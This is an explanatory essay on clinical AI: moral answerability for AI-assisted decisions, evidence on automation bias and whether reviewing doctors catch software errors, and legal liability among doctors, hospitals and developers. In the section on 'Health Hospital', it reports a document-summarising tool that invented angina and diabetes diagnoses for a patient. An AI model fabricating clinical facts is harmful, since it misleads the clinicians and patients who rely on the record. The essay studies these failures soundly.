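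The difficulty is then practical. A patient can't question everyone who worked on a piece of software, and Kiener thinks that singling out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. But he also allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer and that it may be appropriate to approach them first, which suggests a partial solution. A hospital could also appoint one person to collect the answers and give them to the patient.

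Shoemaker disagrees about the lorry driver because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's bad luck does not. Kiener admits that he has no decisive argument, only what he considers the best explanation of what the driver ought to do. He also suggests that a working system of answerability might remove the need for blame, except where the answers reveal a fault. This is optimistic, because a patient who has broken a hip and hears twelve people sincerely explain that they took care may still reasonably think that something is wrong with the organisation.

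### Taking responsibility

Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have both argued that people can also make themselves responsible for something just by saying so, much as they create an obligation by promising. The hospital's medical director could tell the woman that he takes responsibility for the discharge tool, even if he had no part in her case. He would then owe her an explanation of what happened and what the hospital is doing about it.

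The main objection is that nobody can create responsibility from nothing. Kiener can reply, using strict answerability, that if the director approved the tool, he was already one of the many answerable people, and that volunteering makes it fair for the woman to hold him to it. Kiener (2025) develops both ideas in a book about the lorry driver, whose case he presents as a paradox of three claims that each seem plausible but cannot all be true.

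However, if the director did nothing wrong, saying that he accepts the blame does not make him blameworthy, just as confessing to a crime does not make an innocent person guilty. And if taking responsibility is optional, perhaps nobody will do it. A hospital could solve this by naming someone before it starts using a tool and making it part of that person's job to answer for the tool.

If the hospital names as responsible someone who can inspect the tool's results and withdraw it, that person can give the woman a useful answer. Having every ward doctor click a box accepting responsibility for the tool's output could oblige the doctors to explain what they did, but it would not give them any more control over the tool or knowledge of its faults.

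### From the software to the doctor

Even if software cannot be responsible, it does not follow that the doctor who used it must be. People often argue this way, but the argument also needs the premises that somebody is always responsible when a patient is harmed and that the treating doctor is the only other candidate.

Even if an AI system can't be responsible for a harm, the clinician who used it isn't necessarily responsible either. Some harms are accidents for which nobody is to blame. When somebody is to blame, it may be a developer, a hospital manager or an insurer. If a scalpel snaps during an operation, the scalpel is not responsible, but the surgeon may not be either. She may have misused it, the hospital may have ignored earlier breakages, the manufacturer may have sold a bad batch, or the steel may have had a flaw that no one could detect.

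A case for holding the doctor responsible has to rest on facts about the doctor. Justia Verdict states that physicians have an ethical and legal obligation to accept responsibility for their decisions. It also observes that when a doctor and an opaque system disagree, the doctor has no basis for judging which of them is right. These claims are compatible if accepting responsibility means answering for the decision, since a doctor can always say what he did and why. They are much harder to reconcile if it means accepting blame for an error he had no way to find. (Whether he must pay compensation is a separate, legal question.)

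The ward doctor could see that the woman was breathless on the way to the bathroom, and he could have asked who would be at home. If he ignored these concerns because the tool had put her on the list, she has a strong complaint against him because of his promise to her. But he could not tell that the tool had learned from days when the hospital was short of beds. If that caused the mistake, and he had asked sensible questions and received reassuring answers, his signature shows only that he was the last person to handle the decision.

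## Does a reviewing clinician catch the system's errors?

A doctor's signature protects the patient only if the doctor would refuse to sign a bad recommendation. The doctor must also accept good recommendations, since rejecting everything would catch every error but make the software useless. They have to do both in the time available on the ward.

Suppose an AI system reads 100 scans and gets 5 of them wrong. A doctor who reviews its reports catches 40 per cent of the errors, so he corrects 2 and misses 3. He also wrongly overturns 4 per cent of the 95 correct reports, which adds 3.8 errors on average. His review therefore raises the total from 5 errors to 6.8. The table shows how the same doctor would do with less accurate systems.

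| AI errors in 100 cases | Errors he corrects | Errors he adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 15.2 |

If e is the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that he wrongly overturns, review reduces the number of errors only when

ec > (1 − e)f.

If 5 per cent of the system's reports are wrong, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong report as a correct one to remove more errors than he adds. This doctor is only 10 times as likely. If 1 per cent are wrong, the ratio must be more than 99. A reviewer can therefore reduce errors with a mediocre system and add to them with a better one, even if his skill stays the same.

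The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. Missing a cancer is usually much worse than ordering an unnecessary second scan. This doctor's review is still worthwhile if the errors he corrects are, on average, more than 1.9 times as harmful as the ones he adds. But at three minutes a case, he also spends five hours reviewing cases for every two errors he corrects.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

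Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have prevailed. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in an experiment published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the product did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build confidence in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

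*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Even the best group therefore corrected fewer than half of the errors, so the 40 per cent in the opening example is not especially pessimistic.

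The radiologists also rated about a fifth of the mammograms wrongly when the suggestion was right. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 mistakes in the 40 test cases. On these averages, the least experienced radiologists made about 15, and the very experienced between 11 and 12. (BI-RADS has neighbouring grades on which experts often disagree, so some of these mistakes would have been small.)

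Sánchez warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The radiologists also didn't read any of the mammograms unaided, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have got right alone.

In an eye-tracking study that he describes, ten breast-screening readers from the English National Health Service (NHS) looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Working alone, they found a median of 71 per cent of the cancers that the AI had missed, compared with 39 per cent when they had the AI's help. The lack of a prompt seems to have reassured them. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers deliberately filled the test with AI errors and the group of readers was small.

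Even with this effect, the prompts may not be harmful overall. Suppose the AI misses 10 cancers in every 100. At these rates, readers would find about 7 of the 10 on their own and about 4 with the AI, a loss of 3. The AI would still be worth having if its prompts helped readers find more than 3 extra cancers among the other 90.

People also follow bad advice from other people. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Asking a senior colleague to check the output may therefore not help much if the ward doctor defers to the colleague.

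### Explanations that don't expose the fault

If reviewers accept wrong outputs because they can't see how the system reached them, an explanation might help. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

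Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. Predictions from a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. Predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points.

Some of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With a biased model, the map could highlight areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have alerted clinicians to the problem. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over clinicians who saw no map was not statistically significant. Most clinicians apparently did not use the map to reject the prediction.

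Other studies are more encouraging. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 53 dealt with explanations or statements of uncertainty. In 38 of these, explanations improved understanding or accuracy. In 22, some kinds of explanation made the work harder or led people to rely on the AI too much. (Some studies found both.)

Whether a clinician catches an error may depend on how easily they can check the output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is hard to verify independently. If software marks a possible fracture, a doctor can check that part of the bone in seconds, but checking a software diagnosis of heart failure in a breathless patient takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez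 suggests that this is why AI has helped more with finding things in images than with open-ended diagnosis, though he notes that nobody has tested the idea directly.

### Doctors given faulty advice by a language model

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis and several plausible reasons for it. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested how 44 doctors would handle such errors. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

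Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half the doctors and planted serious errors in three of the six for the other half. About 70 per cent of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that doctors given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the group given unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent in the group given errors. Only half of the second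 group's cases contained errors, so the drop in those cases was probably larger than these averages suggest.

The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by a model's errors after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained doctors. It also had no group working without AI, so it does not establish that doctors would be better off without a model that is sometimes wrong.

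A 2026 trial tested a remedy with 72 doctors, again with training in AI. They worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. According to *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

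This result is promising because a hospital could add such a signal cheaply, and it shows a busy doctor which outputs deserve attention. But three other models will probably detect an error planted by a researcher more easily than a mistake that language models tend to make. If all the models had learned the same outdated advice, the light would still be green. The trial also gave both signals to the same doctors, so it cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure.

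### Doctor, AI or both: written cases

A hospital deciding whether to require review needs to know whether a doctor with AI does better than either alone. Most comparisons of all three use written cases. The best-known, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose complex cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, and the others 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

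The confidence interval for the model's effect on the doctors' scores ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, so a modest improvement is possible. But the doctors scored far below the model they were using. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not measure which. If they dismissed correct suggestions, the problem was the opposite of automation bias, and warning them to be more sceptical would have made it worse.

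GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later evidence on doctors working with AI is mixed. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. It also describes research showing that highly trained experts are the most prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust software's advice even after learning that the software is more accurate. Doctors can therefore accept wrong outputs too readily and also reject right ones, and both habits increase the number of errors that remain after review.

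In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors received spoken suggestions from an AI while they were still questioning a simulated patient. This is more realistic than a written case, but the study also found a sign of over-reliance. The paper cites recent work suggesting that language models help doctors more when the doctors have had training or when the software fits into a collaborative way of working.

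Published studies as a whole look much more positive than the language-model trials. Strong and colleagues found that 121 of the 140 studies they reviewed reported positive results. They caution that this doesn't show how well collaboration works, because the studies used very different measures of success, including users' acceptance of the software. Only 86 of the studies compared people working with AI to people working without it. Only 4 of the 26 studies about treatment decisions measured success by patient outcomes.

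### Doctor, AI or both: real care

Evidence from real patients covers narrower tasks. Sánchez reports a trial of 685 colonoscopies in which software that highlights possible growths helped doctors find more adenomas, which are growths that can become cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8 per cent of patients with the software and 40.4 per cent without it. But ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026) reports that experienced examiners in a 2026 trial in German private practices did about equally well with and without AI. The investigators acknowledged that their trial might have missed a smaller effect.

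AI has also worked without a specialist's review. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an autonomous system for examining eye photographs identified 87.2 per cent of those with the eye disease it screens for and cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. These results met the targets the researchers had agreed with the American regulator. The system answers one question about one kind of image, so its success gives little guidance on whether software could decide when an 81-year-old should go home.

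*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers checked whether the doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, and the groups did not differ significantly in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is some reassurance that doctors seeing real patients do not adopt whatever a model writes. However, the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show how many the doctors would have caught.

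None of these trials compared doctors alone, AI alone and the two together. The finding that AI alone can do best comes mainly from written cases, where someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. Because he was there, the ward doctor learned that the woman was breathless on the way to the bathroom. A written case would either give the model that fact or leave it out for everyone.

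### After the prompts are switched off

A reviewer needs to be able to do the task without the AI to recognise its mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines whether doctors lose this ability.

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software for detecting growths during colonoscopies. They were taking part in a trial in which the software was on some days and off on others, so researchers could compare how doctors performed without it before and after they had become used to it. The nineteen doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

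In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4 per cent among the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

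The researchers did not randomise exposure to AI, and other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that a heavier workload could have caused the drop. He also doubted that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

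Another result in the paper supports this caution. With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they had it. If the software was helping and nothing else had changed, the figure should have risen. Either detection had fallen for some other reason, such as different patients or more hurried examinations, or the doctors had become less attentive even with the AI on.

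Okumura's team, working at a single centre, followed doctors for longer and found no decline across more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies over three years. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better, even when they worked without the software, and the weaker ones stayed the same. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the software and that none of the doctors were beginners.

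The two studies leave the question open for experienced doctors. Trainees may be at greater risk, since they could come to depend on the prompts before learning to work without them, but neither study tested this. If routine use reduces unaided detection, trials run after doctors have adopted the software could overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues point out that a comparison made after the software arrived would show it raising detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, even though detection had been higher before anyone used it.

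### Two radiologists or one

The strongest evidence for combining doctors and AI comes from Swedish breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

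The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. An early safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, covered the first 80,033. Radiologists using AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the other group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. In the full trial, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000.

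Finding more cancers does not necessarily help the women, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused trouble. The number of cancers that appear between screenings is a more useful measure, since it includes cancers the readers missed. It also addresses the worry raised by the eye-tracking study, because if a low score had made the single radiologist less careful, many of the missed cancers would have turned up in the next two years.

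*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval is just inside that limit.

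| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was too small to prove that AI reduced the number of cancers that appear between screenings. Adjusted for group size, the radiologists with AI found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers may otherwise have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier could be valuable. Others might never have harmed anyone. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses, so it cannot show how many were of each kind.

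MASAI is good evidence for this way of dividing the work, but it did not test the usual kind of review, in which a clinician approves a machine's finished decision. A radiologist still read every mammogram and decided what to do. The software directed the second radiologist's time to the women most likely to have cancer, and the investigators judged the arrangement by the women's outcomes.

### Angina at "Health Hospital"

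In the summer of 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening. He had never had diabetes. The next day, at a routine blood test, a nurse questioned an entry in his medical record, and they went through it together.

The entry came from Annie, a tool made by Anima Health that summarises documents for doctors' surgeries. It listed chest pain, breathlessness, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses. The man had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis, which the entry did not mention. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital" and its address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

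The surgery had a person checking the tool's work. An NHS representative said the practice made limited use of supervised AI and called the episode "a one-off case of human error". A medical summariser, who condenses incoming documents for the record, had noticed mistakes in the draft but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one.

On this account, the reviewer caught the error, but the patient still got the wrong record. The phrase "human error" describes the last step fairly, but it leaves out that the software had invented the diagnoses and that the surgery's system let a draft with known mistakes enter the record. Automatically deleting the draft once someone had corrected it would have prevented this failure. It is hard to know whether this was a one-off without comparing a sample of other summaries with the original letters.

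The man was not seriously harmed, partly because the nurse could ask him about his health. A doctor treating him while he was unconscious would have had only the record.

### Conditions for useful review

The evidence best supports giving the reviewing clinician information that doesn't come from the system. The nurse in London had the patient in front of her. In the 2026 trial, doctors did better when other models had rated the advice. In a separate Swedish breast-screening study, radiologists read examinations without seeing the AI's result, and those that either the AI or the radiologists found suspicious went to a joint discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. A hospital could similarly ask the ward doctor to record, before he sees the tool's list, whether he thinks a patient is ready to leave.

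Cigna's 1.2-second reviews of insurance claims suggest that reviewers need time to catch errors, but time alone isn't enough. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each case and still followed bad advice. None of these experiments gave some reviewers more time than others, so they cannot show how much extra time would help.

The error rate affects where a hospital should spend that time. Suppose that 4 of the 5 errors in the opening example fall among 20 cases that the system marks as uncertain. If the doctor reviews only those 20, he corrects 1.6 errors and adds 0.64, so the total falls from 5 to about 4, and he finishes in one hour. Reviewing all 100 cases took five hours and raised the total to 6.8. But nobody sees the error the system made confidently, so the hospital would still need to check a random sample of the other 80.

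The authority to disagree has the least experimental evidence, though the argument for it is strong. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who judges a patient's thyroid lump to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she could be held responsible if the tool turns out to be right. The extra work and risk give a tired doctor reason to agree with the tool. The ward doctor has a further reason, because his managers receive a weekly report of his refusals.

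Hospitals often record how frequently clinicians override a system, but this rate doesn't measure how many of its errors they catch. The doctor in the opening example overturns 5.8 reports in every 100, close to the system's error rate of 5 in 100, but about two-thirds of the reports he overturns were correct. To find out whether he is catching errors, the hospital could plant known errors among his cases, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients, and have someone independently re-examine the outputs he overturns. With 50 planted errors, it could estimate the share he catches to within about 14 percentage points.

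## Who is liable when an AI-influenced decision harms a patient?

A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department at night with a headache after falling from a ladder. A scan shows a thin layer of blood between his brain and skull, but the hospital's software marks the scan as normal. The radiologist, who has 40 other scans waiting, looks at it briefly and agrees. The patient goes home and collapses the next morning. He survives, but one side of his body is permanently weak. He can no longer work, and his losses come to $4 million.

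This case is invented, though hospitals do use software that looks for bleeding on head scans. The patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital, the developer or all three. The table shows roughly what he would have to prove in an American court, but the details vary by state.

| Defendant | What the patient must prove | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Her care fell below a competent radiologist's, and proper care would probably have prevented the disability | The bleed was easy to miss, or earlier treatment would not have helped |
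| Hospital | It is answerable for the radiologist's negligence, or was itself careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the software | It followed the developer's instructions, and the radiologist made the decision |
| Developer | The software was defective or lacked an adequate warning, and this caused the disability | No such software finds every bleed, and a doctor was supposed to check |

Judges have had little chance to apply these rules to AI. When Michelle Mello and Neel Guha of Stanford reviewed American court decisions about software injuries for the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024, they had to rely mostly on cases about older kinds of software.

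### The radiologist

A radiologist can miss a bleed without being negligent. She is negligent if she failed to do what a competent radiologist would have done in the same circumstances, and each side calls experts to testify about that. English courts similarly ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did and whether those doctors' reasons withstand scrutiny.

The software's answer does not excuse the radiologist, because her job was to read the scan herself, but it is still part of the circumstances. Her lawyer could argue that many careful radiologists would have missed a faint bleed that a well-tested program had also missed. The patient's lawyer could show the jury how long the radiologist had the scan open, which the hospital's system probably recorded.

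He must also prove that the delay made a difference. Suppose he had a 45 per cent chance of a good recovery with surgery that night and a 15 per cent chance by the next morning. Under the traditional rule he loses, because he would probably have been disabled anyway. Some states compensate patients for the lost chance itself, where he might receive 30 per cent of his $4 million losses, or $1.2 million. If surgery that night had offered a 65 per cent chance, he could recover the full $4 million under the traditional rule. The rest of this example assumes that prompt surgery would probably have prevented his disability.

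### The hospital

If the hospital employs the radiologist, it normally has to pay for her negligence. But many American radiologists work for separate companies, so the patient may have to argue that the hospital presented her to patients as a member of its own staff.

The patient can also claim that the hospital itself was negligent. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court listed four duties that a hospital owes directly to patients: to take reasonable care to keep its facilities and equipment safe and adequate, to select competent doctors, to oversee the people who practise medicine there, and to adopt and enforce adequate rules. Although the case did not involve AI, these duties carry over fairly easily. A hospital would be in a weak position if it installed the software without testing it on its own scans, did nothing after hearing about earlier missed bleeds,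 or cut the time for each scan because the software was supposed to have made reading faster.

Recent rules give him other standards to point to. A federal anti-discrimination rule requires "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discriminatory harm from clinical algorithms, according to a summary by the American Medical Association (AMA), which opposed that part of the rule. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) reports that California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. A hospital that sends managers a weekly list of doctors who refused the software's advice might have trouble showing that it protects that judgement.

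Causation is harder to prove. Suppose he argues that the hospital should never have bought the software because it makes radiologists less careful. Suppose also that they find 70 of every 100 such bleeds when working alone, but only 40 after the software has marked the scan as normal. (The NHS eye-tracking study found a drop of about this size for mammograms.) Of the 60 patients whose bleeds are then missed, 30 would have been missed anyway. The chance that the purchase harmed this patient is therefore exactly 50 per cent, and a civil court requires more than 50 per cent. If radiologists found 39 bleeds with the software instead of 40, he would just meet that standard. No study of reading behaviour is precise enough to settle a case on that margin, so his lawyer would do better to look for evidence about this particular reading.

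### The developer

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for injuries that a defective product causes. For most software, the patient would allege either a bad design or an inadequate warning. To prove a bad design in many states, he must show that a reasonable alternative, such as a version trained on more scans with thin bleeds, would have avoided the injury. Causation is easier to prove here than it was against the hospital, because the comparison is with software that would have flagged his scan, and the radiologist would very probably have looked again if it had.

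A missed bleed does not prove that the software is defective. If the developer said that 1 in 100 scans marked normal would contain a bleed, and that is what happens, the software is working as described. The patient would have to show that a better design was feasible, or that the software did worse on some kinds of scan than the developer disclosed.

Several legal doctrines also favour the developer. American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the maker of a chatbot app. A developer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. Federal law blocks most state claims about devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review, but most AI devices reached the market by an easier route that generally leaves such claims open.

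The intended use matters too. The agency has a category for software that only moves suspicious scans to the front of the queue. If such a program does not flag a scan, that means only that it did not move the scan forward. A hospital that treats the scan as normal is using the program for a purpose its maker never claimed. The developer would then blame the hospital, unless the developer's salespeople had encouraged the practice.

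Whichever claim he brings, he needs to know what the software did that night. *AI liability*, an opinion article in Becker's Hospital Review that proposes a framework for hospitals, points out that nobody can establish the cause of an injury without knowing which version of a model ran, what it produced and how uncertain it was. If the developer updates its model every month and keeps no old versions, his case could be almost impossible to prove.

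### Who pays after the contracts

Suppose the jury assigns 25 per cent of the fault to the radiologist, 35 per cent to the hospital and 40 per cent to the developer. If each pays its own share, the radiologist owes $1 million, the hospital $1.4 million and the developer $1.6 million.

The hospital may have signed a contract that changes this. If it agreed to indemnify the developer (cover its losses) for claims arising from clinical use, the hospital pays $3 million and the developer pays nothing. Another common clause caps what the developer can owe its customer, perhaps at a year's fees. In some states a patient can collect the whole award from one defendant. If he collects it from the hospital and the cap is $200,000, the hospital can recover only that much of the developer's $1.6 million.

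These clauses bind only the parties that signed them, so the patient can still sue the developer. Courts will not enforce all of them, especially if the wording is unclear about whether the indemnity covers the developer's own negligence. The clauses still affect safety. If retraining the model for $500,000 would have prevented this injury, a developer facing a $1.6 million payment has a reason to do it. A developer with an indemnity has much less reason, and the hospital that will pay cannot retrain the model.

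Small practices probably get the worst terms, because they have little bargaining power and may accept an online agreement without reading it. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece, criticises terms that put all the risk of the model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It argues that disclaiming all liability was tolerable when software scheduled appointments, but not when it writes a suicide risk assessment. It calls for vendors to offer clear performance claims and real indemnification, and suggests that investors ask founders how they divide liability with clinicians.

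### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A radiologist can get into legal trouble for agreeing with AI software when it is wrong or disagreeing when it is right. *Medical Economics* calls this a "no-win" position in *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, an article about a *JAMA Health Forum* brief. The brief raises the concern that doctors are expected to rely on systems whose workings they cannot see while remaining fully accountable for the outcome.

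In 2019 Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *JAMA* that a doctor is most likely to be liable when she follows AI advice to do something unusual and the patient is harmed, because courts compare doctors with the usual standard of care. If she rejects correct but unusual advice and gives the standard treatment, she is generally safe. The legally safest use of AI would therefore be to confirm what she already planned to do, which would waste much of its value.

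However, Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard may come to include AI, so that a doctor could be negligent for not using it. Courts normally wait for the profession to adopt a practice before requiring it, but not always. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors liable for not giving a woman in her twenties and early thirties a simple pressure test for glaucoma, even though the profession did not routinely test people under 40 at the time. The test was cheap and harmless. A lawyer could say the same of a good bleed detector, but whether the comparison holds would depend on evidence about how doctors perform with it, since a detector could harm patients by making radiologists less careful.

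### What mock jurors decided

In a 2021 study, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested some of these predictions on 2,000 American adults. Each participant read one of four versions of a story in which a doctor chose a drug dose and the patient was then harmed. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then judged how reasonable the doctor had been.

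Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But when the advice was to depart from standard care, rejecting it gave doctors no similar protection. This is more favourable to AI than Price and his colleagues had predicted, because participants seem to have given some weight to the software's advice as well as to ordinary practice.

A 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, is closer to the invented case. The researchers asked 1,334 American adults whether a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer had met her duty of care, and varied what they told participants about AI. The table shows the share who said she had not, and so sided with the patient.

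| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned that 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and participants learned that half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The second row matches the radiologist's situation in the invented case. When a radiologist missed a brain bleed, the share against her was 6 points lower if the software had missed it too than if there was no AI, a difference that could easily be chance. If the software had found the bleed, the share was almost 17 points higher than with no AI. A doctor can therefore lose more when AI disagrees with her than she can gain when it agrees.

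Information about the error rate made a large difference for the brain bleed. The differences for lung cancer were in the same direction but too small to distinguish from chance. When half of the alarms are false, a radiologist has good reason not to accept every one, and participants apparently understood this. A hospital that measures its software's error rates is therefore collecting evidence that could help its doctors in court, or hurt them if the software is very accurate.

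Jurors also see an unrepresentative sample of a doctor's decisions. If a radiologist overrules 30 false alarms and one correct alarm, only the patient whose alarm was correct will sue. The radiologist can most easily protect herself by ordering another scan after every alarm, which costs money and exposes patients to radiation.

These experiments are better evidence about first reactions than about verdicts. Participants read a short summary on their own, while real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims also settle or fail before trial, although lawyers' guesses about what a jury would decide affect the settlements.

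Bernstein's participants also did not divide blame between defendants. A survey by Dhruv Khullar and colleagues, published in 2021, asked about this more directly. About 66 per cent of the public and 57 per cent of doctors thought the doctor should be liable for an injury involving an AI tool. Doctors were more likely than the public to hold the vendor liable, at 44 per cent compared with 33 per cent.

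### Two proposals for dividing liability

The American Medical Association (AMA) has been trying to shift some of this burden away from doctors. On 29 October 2026, it released a framework for clinical AI liability that assigns separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that doctors should not be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when much of its design and deployment is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts.

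The association had set out the underlying principle two weeks earlier in a governance framework for AI systems that perform clinical functions. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that it asks healthcare providers to settle who is accountable by four criteria: what each party had the authority to decide, what it controlled, what it knew about the risks, and whether it could have prevented the harm. Neither this framework nor the later one is binding.

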